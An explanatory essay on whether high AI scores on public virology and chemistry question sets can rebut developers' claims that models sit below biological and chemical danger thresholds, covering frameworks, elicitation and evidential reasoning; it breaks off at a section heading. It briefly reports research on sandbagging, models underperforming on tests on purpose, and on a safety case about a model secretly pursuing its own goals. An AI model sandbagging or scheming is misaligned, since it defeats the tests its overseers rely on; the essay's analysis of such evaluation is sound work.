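# Can high scores on public virology and chemistry tests rebut a developer's claim that its model is below a danger threshold?

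## What does a developer claim when it says a model is below the threshold?

Before releasing a new AI model, the largest AI developers test whether it could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A developer may then announce that the model is below a level of ability that the developer defined in advance as dangerous. Outsiders can rarely repeat the developer's tests, but they can test the same model on published exam questions, and the results can seem inconsistent with the announcement.

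OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued that April, claims that even the company's most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Two months later, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight developers for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. By then AI models were outscoring human specialists on a demanding published test of practical virology. Such a test scores the model's answers, whereas the developer's claim is about what people can do with the model, so a model could troubleshoot virus experiments better than virologists and still give a beginner no meaningful help towards a weapon. How far the score can count against the claim depends first on exactly what the developer has claimed.

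*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Developers define *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger *safeguards*: training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. A *below-threshold claim* is a developer's statement that a model has not reached a given threshold. Developers usually make it in the *model report*, the document they publish with a model, also called a system card or model card. Outsiders usually use a *hazard question set*, a fixed set of questions about knowledge that could help with weapons work, which a computer can score. The *expert baseline* is what human specialists score on the same questions under stated conditions.

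### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI published its first thresholds in December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk in four levels. A "low" model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A "medium" model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to existing experts who wanted to create a known threat. A "high" model either gave enough of that assistance for "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A "critical" model could enable anyone to create a known threat, enable the creation of a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without a human.

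For known threats, the line between medium and high depended mostly on whom the model helped. OpenAI judged the risk at medium to be limited because experts already have the expertise, whereas opening the field to people with basic training would be "a major increase in accessibility". A model could therefore become a much better assistant to virologists and stay at medium.

The other two leading developers made a similar distinction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set one level for models that significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats and another for models that significantly enable someone with at least a PhD to develop novel ones. Anthropic required stronger protections for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In March 2025 it added a second threshold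 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

All three have since rewritten their documents. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work, and kept "High" and "Critical". High now covers only help to novices with known threats. Helping experts develop new threats counts only under Critical, and only if the threats are highly dangerous. Help to experts with known threats no longer has its own threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers.

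The table covers three frameworks in force in December 2026: OpenAI's 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It gives the threshold in each that most directly concerns people without specialist skills or large resources.

| | OpenAI: "High" | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 |
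|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| To do what | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Cause harm at severe scale in set "reference scenarios" |
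| Compared with what | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | No baseline stated for this threshold | A world without generative AI |
| By how much | "Meaningful" assistance that "enables" them | "Significantly help" | "Additional expected harm" |
| Safeguards | Off: OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses | The threshold describes ability; safeguards come in response | Off: the level applies "absent mitigation measures" |

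Each company also has a second threshold. A model can be above one threshold and below another, and its developer can truthfully report either fact, so a claim to be "below the threshold" means little until the developer names which one. Anthropic's second threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Critical level is broadly similar. Google DeepMind instead added a threshold lower than its first, for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

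### Taking the claim apart

The table lists the parts of any below-threshold claim. A critic who gets one of them wrong may argue against a claim the developer never made.

OpenAI and Anthropic define the people a model might help by their training, while Google DeepMind defines them by their resources. A trained biologist working alone on a small budget fits Google DeepMind's description but is not obviously a novice in OpenAI's sense. Evidence that a model helps such a person would therefore be more relevant to Google DeepMind's claim than to OpenAI's.

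The thresholds also cover different tasks. OpenAI's covers making a known agent, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it and specifies a minimum level of damage. A model that could help novices produce an agent but not deploy it would cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's.

Whether a model is below the threshold depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Under that wording, a developer cannot defend a below-threshold claim by pointing out that rival chatbots already give the same help, because the baseline excludes those chatbots too. However, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves to consider other companies' models when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. Anthropic uses a later baseline for its novel-weapons threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

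None of the three puts a number on how much help is too much. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the wording of the High threshold leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Even if the effect were measured, people could disagree about whether it crossed the threshold. Suppose that 2 novices in 100 complete a task with the internet alone and 6 in 100 complete it with a model. That is a threefold uplift, or a gain of four percentage points, and the word "meaningful" doesn't specify which figure counts.

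Developers sometimes set a numerical cutoff for a particular experiment. In a trial of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the cutoff for "significant additional risk" at five times the performance of people using only the internet. Ho and Berg noted that the internet group scored 25%, which would put the cutoff at 125%, and that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Readers also could not tell where the multiplier came from.

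Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model before and after safeguards, and the second rating decided whether it could release the model. A final rating of "medium" could therefore mean either that the model lacked the ability or that refusals and filters were holding it back. Under the current framework, OpenAI first judges capability, using a version of the model that rarely refuses, the highest settings and the best supporting software it has. It considers safeguards only afterwards. A claim that a model is below High now means that it would be below High even with its refusals switched off. The claim that safeguards make a model safe to release is separate, and evidence about raw ability does not bear on it in the same way.

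### What a question set records

Three question sets recur in developers' model reports and in outside criticism of them:

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks how to troubleshoot difficult virology experiments, often with images.
- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, asks multiple-choice questions about general biology research, such as spotting errors in laboratory protocols.
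- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) asks multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry.

All of them measure something other than what the thresholds describe. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, turns on a comparison between two probabilities:

P(success | novice with the model) against P(success | novice with the tools of 2021),

where success means that the person has created the threat. A question set with an expert baseline compares the share of questions that the model gets right with the share that specialists get right. Neither number in the second comparison appears in the first. No novice takes part, nobody makes anything, and the yardstick is a specialist rather than a beginner with a search engine.

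Before a model's correct answers can lead to a real-world result, a novice has to know what to ask, recognise a good answer, carry it out by hand and obtain what the work requires. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

The scores are still relevant. OpenAI's definition of the biological and chemical category includes "access to expert knowledge and assistance with laboratory work". Its examples for the tier that corresponds to High are answers containing detailed information that a subject-matter expert could give in conversation, that a non-specialist would struggle to find online, and that allows successful troubleshooting. A good virology test is designed to measure something close to the ability to give such answers.

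Developers also start from tests of this type. At OpenAI, every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests that serve as proxies for the threshold, each with an "indicative" pass mark that the company sets beforehand. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as probing by human experts or studies in a *wet lab*, where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials. The committee then reaches what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. So a model can pass an indicative mark before the company has decided whether it has reached the capability threshold.

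### What follows from crossing

Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model that reaches no threshold acceptable for both further development and release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action on such a model.

A developer takes on further obligations when its model reaches a threshold. OpenAI cannot release a model rated High until it has documented safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and matching security controls. For a model rated Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and supports that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that its measures have reduced the danger enough.

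Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version instead separates what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it will do alone. For the non-novel threshold, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security measures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that commitment holds whatever competitors do.

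A recent case from cybersecurity, which OpenAI handles under the same framework, shows what being unable to rule out a dangerous capability can lead a developer to do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Although OpenAI had not established that Astra had crossed the threshold, it tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

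A developer has reasons to prefer the finding "below". The safeguards required above the threshold take time and money and can delay a release, and filters will sometimes block legitimate biologists. The developer also writes the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the result. Ho and Berg note that one could argue AI companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous biological abilities or test for them too lightly, and suggest that third-party evaluations may therefore deserve more trust.

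The incentive is real, but it does not show that any particular claim is false, and developers have sometimes acted against it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The incentive is probably strongest for the first model to approach a threshold, because a company can reuse safeguards once it has built them. OpenAI expects most later releases to need few new ones. After that, a developer has most reason to avoid finding that a model has reached the next higher threshold.

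## Why can a low score prove more than a high one?

To *rule out* a capability is to show that a model lacks it, and to *rule it in* is to show that the model has it. Anthropic could do neither for Claude Opus 4. Question sets are most useful while models still do badly on them, because a low score helps rule a capability out. Once a model scores well, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the high score is not equally good evidence that the model has the capability.

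Ho and Berg took a low score on the published biology tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but called a high score "highly ambiguous". Luca Righetti had already complained of the tests' "weird one-directionality" in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), meaning that a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

Getting from a test score to a conclusion about a capability threshold takes two inferences: from the score to what the model can do with questions of this type, and from there to what a person could do with the model's help. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a test proves that a model has an ability, while failure proves very little. Their claim concerns the first inference, so it doesn't contradict the view that a low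 score can prove more than a high one about the threshold. With a high score, most of the doubt is about the second inference, whereas with a low score it is about whether the model really can't answer the questions. If it can't, the conclusion about the person follows fairly easily.

### From the score to the model's ability

Barnett and Thiergart describe a success as setting a *lower bound* on what the model can do. They argue that a failure does not set an *upper bound*, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the model's best performance. Getting that performance through prompting, tools and further training is called *elicitation*.

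Their main example comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime, a later effort at Google, gave the same model better supporting software. The model then exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

A tester who had stopped at 5% would have reported the result correctly but been badly wrong about the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one test set-up. It also cites work by the evaluator METR in which, on some tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

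A model can also score misleadingly low for reasons other than missing tools. It may refuse to state a hazardous fact it knows, so *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge and refusal separately. It could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes from a formal analysis that tests of behaviour give no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

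High scores do not have this problem, since clumsy prompting will not make a model look better at troubleshooting virus experiments than it is. But a model can score high with a narrower ability than the questions are meant to test, for instance if it saw them in training. Barnett and Thiergart add that if a model answers 60% of a question set correctly, testers can expect about the same on more questions from that set, but real-world tasks do not come from it.

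They call the lack of upper bounds a fundamental limitation. For misuse by people, though, their own argument allows for a weaker standard that would be good enough. Attackers can use only the abilities they elicit, so a developer's testers need to elicit more than attackers can, not everything the model can do. The testers start with advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the option of training it further on the dangerous task.

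Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and the testers' advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the model. But they think testers can probably outdo amateurs, and OpenAI's High threshold is about novices. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out how a developer could build such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer would describe the ways an attack could happen, derive test tasks from them, justify the test conditions, and only then cite the results. A low score backed by this sort of work is good evidence for a claim about novices.

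### From the model's ability to the threat

Suppose that any model able to coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus could also explain why a virus experiment had failed, which is the ability the test measures. A model that cannot explain the failure then cannot do the coaching, but one that can explain it may still lack other abilities that coaching requires.

Righetti turned this into a rule that a test supports a below-threshold claim if the test is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. Righetti applied the rule to OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and found that the published tests did not show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

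The word "clearly" matters in both conditions. Questions written to challenge professional biologists may include problems that someone making a known weapon never has to solve, so a model could fail them and still be a useful guide. A narrow failure is also weak evidence. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system that only just fails at every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skill from material in the conversation. The person using the model may also fill some of the gaps.

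When Righetti's essay appeared in August 2024, models were doing well on some biology tests and poorly on harder ones. The UK AI Safety Institute had asked experts to write biology questions that a web search would not answer, and the best models did as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each question and could look up anything they liked. Righetti did not think this showed that a model could teach a layperson to make a weapon, because laboratory work requires much more than recalling facts. On FutureHouse's questions about faulty laboratory protocols, models scored well below PhD researchers, and Righetti found that reassuring for the time being. But the researchers had tools and the models did not, so part of the gap may have come from poor elicitation.

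Righetti expected that once a model passed the protocol questions, the argument would move on to whether a layperson could use its advice. Even if a model helped laypeople in a laboratory study, some experts would have credible objections. Righetti warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every dangerous-capability test then in existence, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action.

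Ho and Berg reported that by June 2025 models had clearly passed the expert baselines on most published multiple-choice biology tests, having been mostly below them in early 2023. Yet Ho and Berg did not think the existing evaluations gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because there are limits to what such evaluations can show.

Some developers' procedures use the same one-way logic. In one framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer commits to in-depth tests if the preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". Treating a high preliminary score as a reason to test further seems sensible. But in the quoted passage, the developer commits to elicitation only for the in-depth tests. Good elicitation matters most when a developer clears a model because of a low score,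 and this procedure allows that at the preliminary stage.

The table puts the two inferences together.

| | Can the model answer questions of this type? | Does the model give people uplift towards a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Yes | Unclear, because the real task demands more than the test |
| Low score | Probably not, if elicitation was thorough; otherwise unclear | Probably not, if elicitation was thorough, the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly failed |

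A developer that relies on a low score needs all three conditions in the last cell to hold. If it is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 86% sure of all three. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in part of an argument that a model could not help cyberattackers. That part had only seven components, but they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all seven.

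Still, a developer can reduce doubts about a low score by giving the model better tools or choosing a test that is more obviously easier than carrying out the threat. The doubt about a high score is harder to remove, because a rise from 80% to 95% adds no evidence about whether a novice could use the model's answers.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. A model that has crossed it beats the experts on a question set 95% of the time. A model that hasn't still beats them 60% of the time, because answering the questions is easier than enabling a novice.

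Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 200 that have crossed the threshold, 190 beat the experts. Of the 800 that have not, 480 beat them. That makes 670 high scorers, of which 190 have crossed:

P(crossed | high score) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%.

The other 330 models score low, and only 10 (about 3%) have crossed the threshold. So a high score raises the estimate from 20% to 28%, whereas a low score lowers it to about 3%.

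A result is stronger evidence for a claim the more likely it is when the claim is true than when it is false. A high score is about 1.6 times as likely from a model that has crossed the threshold as from one that has not, while a low score is eight times as likely from a model that has not crossed it as from one that has. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend weighing evidence this way in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, and trace the idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking in the Second World War. Their example is a report that a system "passed N tests". If the testers allow failures along the way, almost any system will pass N tests eventually, so the report does little to distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones.

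The same thing happens to a high score when nearly every new model beats the experts. If the 60% becomes 90%, a high score raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. The model may perform as impressively as before, but a model below the threshold would almost certainly have scored as high.

Poor elicitation instead weakens the evidence from a low score. If the 60% figure applies again, and a model over the threshold scores low 30% of the time because testers fail to get its best performance, a low score lowers the estimate only to 16%.

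| Invented assumptions | Estimate after a high score | Estimate after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of models over the threshold beat the experts, and 60% of those below it | 28% | 3% |
| The same, but 90% of models below the threshold beat the experts | 21% | 11% |
| Poor elicitation: 70% of models over the threshold beat the experts, and 60% of those below it | 23% | 16% |

In the last row, readers can't learn much from either result. If a developer reports a low score without describing its elicitation, readers can't tell whether the top row or the bottom one applies.

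The final estimate also depends on the starting estimate. Under the assumptions in the top row, a critic who began at 60% would move to about 70% after a high score. That critic and the person who began at 20% agree on how strong the score is as evidence, but they still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Most of the critic's confidence predates the score, so the critic would have to defend it on other grounds.

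Nobody knows the true values of these probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning exact figures, and prefer to ask in rough terms whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. The exact percentages in the example are only illustrative, but each change would be in the same direction even with quite different numbers.

### Rebutting a claim and undercutting it

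Philosophers distinguish two ways of attacking a conclusion. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates both with swans. Someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one. The black swan is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false. In the second example, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent. The friend's remark removes the reason for believing Herbert, but it is no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Pollock calls this *undercutting*.

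A critic rebuts a developer's claim that its model is below a danger threshold by giving evidence that the model has crossed it. A critic undercuts the claim by showing only that the developer's evidence does not support it, in which case the claim may still be true.

Suppose a developer argues that its model is below the threshold because it is bad at troubleshooting virus experiments, and a model that is bad at this cannot give a novice meaningful help. If an outsider then gets a high score from the same model on a good troubleshooting test, the outsider has shown that the model is not bad at troubleshooting. The developer's argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, because a novice might be unable to use the model's advice.

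Strictly, this attacks a premise, while Pollock's undercutting attacks the link between premise and conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes the two, but explains that in both cases people lose their reasons for a belief without gaining reasons to deny it. That similarity matters more than the difference when judging what a test score proves, so "undercutting" can cover both.

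Without running any test, an outsider can also dispute that a low score shows the model is below the danger threshold. The outsider might accept the low score but argue that the test was harder than carrying out the threat, or that the developer never gave the model the tools it needed.

Safety engineers use the same vocabulary. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, undercutting covers both evidence that is insufficient for the confidence required and a gap between the evidence and the claim. Some engineers use a third term, *undermining*, for arguments that the evidence itself is unreliable, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). The Goal Structuring Notation, a common standard for diagramming safety arguments, includes both rebutting and undercutting, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes.

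Barrett and colleagues applied these ideas to AI. One flaw on their checklist is using "uplift" in a stricter sense in the main claim than in the supporting claims. A critic who shows that a model beats experts and then calls the result uplift makes a similar mistake. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company look for flaws, and compare the outsider to a prosecutor facing a defence lawyer. On this view, finding a flaw in the developer's argument is useful even if the outsider cannot show that the model is dangerous.

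Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because the model did badly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues undercut this argument from low scores. They assessed two claims by asking whether the test results were more likely if each claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the abilities as tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use.

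The same reviewers gave a counterexample to one of its premises, that causing severe harm would take stealth at the level of the best humans. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. This rebuts the premise, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm.

How much a high score weakens a developer's claim therefore depends on the evidence behind that claim. The invented numbers can be applied to two developers. The first bases its claim on a low score, which reduced the estimate from 20% to 3%. Outsiders then get a high score from the same model, so the low score no longer counts and the estimate rises to 28%.

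The other developer ran a human trial, in which novices with the model did no better than novices with the internet. Suppose such a trial finds no benefit 10% of the time if the model has crossed the threshold and 90% of the time if it has not. This result also reduces the estimate from 20% to 3%. But when outsiders publish the same high score for this model, the estimate rises only to 4%, because the score is compatible with the trial's result.

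On these numbers, probably neither model has crossed the threshold. But the developer that relied on the low score needs a new argument that its model is below the threshold, while the argument of the developer that ran the trial is almost as strong as before. If the trial used an earlier model, though, a large rise in scores since then is a good reason to ask whether the result still holds.

Most developers cite a mixture of evidence. In the model reports that Ho and Berg examined in 2025, automatically scored question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Only Anthropic explicitly stated that it had run uplift trials with its current leading models, and those trials used written tasks. OpenAI had run one earlier, with GPT-4. These counts don't show how much weight each company gave its evaluations, but they suggest that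 a below-threshold claim from Google DeepMind would have been the easiest of the three to undercut with test scores.

### Do many high scores add up to a rebuttal?

If the tests were independent, a critic could reasonably argue that five high scores together rebut the developer's claim, even though one proves little. In the example, each high score multiplies the odds that the model has crossed the threshold by about 1.6, so five would raise the estimated probability from 20% to 71%.

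The tests are unlikely to be independent. Independence would require that, among models below the threshold, a model that had beaten the experts on four tests have the same 60% chance on the fifth as any other model. But a model that knows a lot of biology and reasons well will tend to do well on all of them, whether or not it could help a novice make anything. The results that Ho and Berg collected fit this explanation, since scores on most of the published tests approached the maximum over roughly the same two years.

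Suppose instead that, after beating the experts on one test, a model beats them on each further test 98% of the time if it has crossed the threshold and 95% of the time if it has not. Four more high scores would then raise the estimate from 28% to 31%, so the critic's five results together would be only slightly stronger evidence than the first alone.

The tests also all leave out novices, and more tests of the same type will not fill that gap. Developers face the same problem when they collect low scores. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument complained that its stealth tests were less independent than one would expect from their number. If one faulty set-up holds a model back on five tests, all five low scores reflect the same mistake.

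Some tests deserve more weight than others, however. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it targets practical *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down. They thought that models beating expert virologists on it lent special credibility to the idea that models could help amateur bioterrorists, although they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from question sets in general. In the example, a better test is one that fewer models below the threshold can pass. If only 30% of them beat the experts, instead of 60%, a single high score would raise the estimate from 20% to 44%. That is a much bigger change than four more scores on similar tests produced, but the developer's claim would still be more likely true than false. The change would shrink as models improved and more of those below the threshold passed.

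Righetti proposed a test that could rule the danger in: a large randomised trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. If such a trial found a clear benefit for 90% of models over the threshold and 5% of models below it, a positive result would raise the estimated probability that a model is over the threshold from 20% to 82%, which no plausible collection of question sets could do. But Righetti expected people to disagree about how many participants would have to succeed to justify drastic action, and asked whether 5% would be enough, or 50%.

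## What does beating the experts on a question set show?

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to find out whether an AI model could give the sort of advice virologists often seek from colleagues when an experiment fails. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts checked and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

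The VCT questions cover methods that could be used for weapons work as well as medicine. SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous, and it cautions that the test does not measure how dangerous a model is, since researchers use all of these techniques every day for good purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, supported the test's development, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Developers also use the test themselves, so they can hardly dismiss it as something critics made up.

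### Where the 94% comes from

The expert baseline comes from 36 virologists. Each answered only questions in their declared specialties and could use the internet. None of them had written or reviewed the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by co-developers of the test. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in SecureBio's first round of results in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole set.

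Those two percentages come from different selections of questions, so SecureBio calculated a percentile separately by comparing each virologist's score with the model's score on the same questions. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, or about 34 of the 36. This is fairer than comparing the two averages, because some experts may have been given harder questions than others.

However, the percentile shows only how many experts the model outscored, not by how much. With only a few questions, the model may also outscore an expert by luck. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, the only specialist whom OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not outscore had answered only two questions in their field.

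Models have improved since then. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and SecureBio reported that it was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. Its successor scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The highest score SecureBio had seen by September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's 57.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both that score and 55.8% from OpenAI's own run.

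Once a model has outscored all 36 virologists, its percentile cannot rise further. Several models with quite different scores are already "better than every expert", and most new ones probably will be too.

The virologists did worse than SecureBio had expected. The answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had thought at identifying their field's consensus. SecureBio thinks models are good at this because their training data contain so much of the field's writing, which would make asking a model a bit like asking many colleagues at once.

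If that is right, a single virologist is a fairly low bar. OpenAI set a higher one for a private set of 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its baseline was the most common expert answer to each question, which was right 80% of the time. SecureBio's announcement gives only individual scores, and several virologists conferring over a VCT question might do much better than 22%. Beating individual experts is still relevant to uplift, because a novice working in secret could not consult a group of virologists.

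### Picking one answer or all of them

The marking also helps explain why both people and models score so low. Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. This format is called *multiple-response*, unlike the more familiar *single-select* format, in which the test-taker picks one right option.

Guessing helps much less in the multiple-response format. A guess succeeds a quarter of the time when one of four options is right, but four statements that may each be true or false have 16 possible combinations, and ten statements have 1,024.

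The answer format also affects comparisons between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti give o3 as an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). OpenAI's model report used an early single-select version of VCT, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. But when SecureBio tested the same two models in the multiple-response format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

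The stricter marking can widen the gap between models' scores. Suppose every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who judged 81% of statements correctly would get about 35% of the questions completely right, since 0.81⁵ is about 0.35. Someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%.

| | VCT score, multiple-response | Statements judged correctly, if every question had five |
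|---|---|---|
| Average virologist | 22.1% | 74% |
| o1 | 35% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | 90% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real questions vary in length and a person who misunderstands an experiment will probably misjudge several statements about it. o3's score was twice the experts' average, but on these assumptions o3 judged 85 statements in 100 correctly and the experts judged 74. The fairer comparison depends on the use. In a laboratory, one bad piece of advice can ruin an experiment, which is an argument for the all-or-nothing score.

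It isn't clear why both models got 59% on the single-select version. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the test's ceiling. A ceiling so far below 100% would be strange unless many of the questions lacked a single defensible answer. The early version also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results.

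The experts' 22.1% comes from the multiple-response format, but a critic could easily compare it with a model's single-select score by mistake. For o3, that comparison gives a lead of 37 percentage points, when the like-for-like lead is about 22. For o1, it gives a lead of 37 points instead of 13. Reed and colleagues made the same mismatched comparison in a chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, although they disclosed the mismatch in the caption.

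### LAB-Bench and the problem of planted errors

ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, also tests troubleshooting. FutureHouse put mistakes into published laboratory protocols and described what would happen if someone followed them. The test-taker has to choose the correction. Ho and Berg doubted that these mistakes resemble the ones people really make, and pointed out that anyone using a published protocol could look up the correct version. Another part of LAB-Bench, Cloning Scenarios, asks about multi-step work with DNA. FutureHouse did not design either part to measure dangerous abilities.

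By April 2025, o3 had scored 78% on ProtocolQA, where human experts averaged 79%, according to AI Frontiers. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts on six tests, including ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. The model beat the experts on three, and its scores on the others were plausibly within the margin of error.

GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest virology score SecureBio had seen, scored well below a strong biologist on questions without answer options. The questions came from ProtocolQA and concern mistakes that OpenAI itself calls egregious. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them as short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. The score at the 80th percentile of this group was 54%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 41%.

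Having to write the answers can't be the whole explanation, because Astra did better on another written test. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 protocols that they had used and that were not available online, and to devise three realistic failures for each. Astra scored 48%, while the 80th percentile score among 12 experts was 36%. This test looks harder than ProtocolQA, and the experts did do worse on it, but Astra did better. A critic could quote Astra's result on VCT and a developer could quote its result on ProtocolQA, and both would be accurate.

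After adjusting for refusals, OpenAI found that Astra scored above the indicative mark on three of the four tests the company uses for the High threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change that conclusion.

### WMDP and answers that give themselves away

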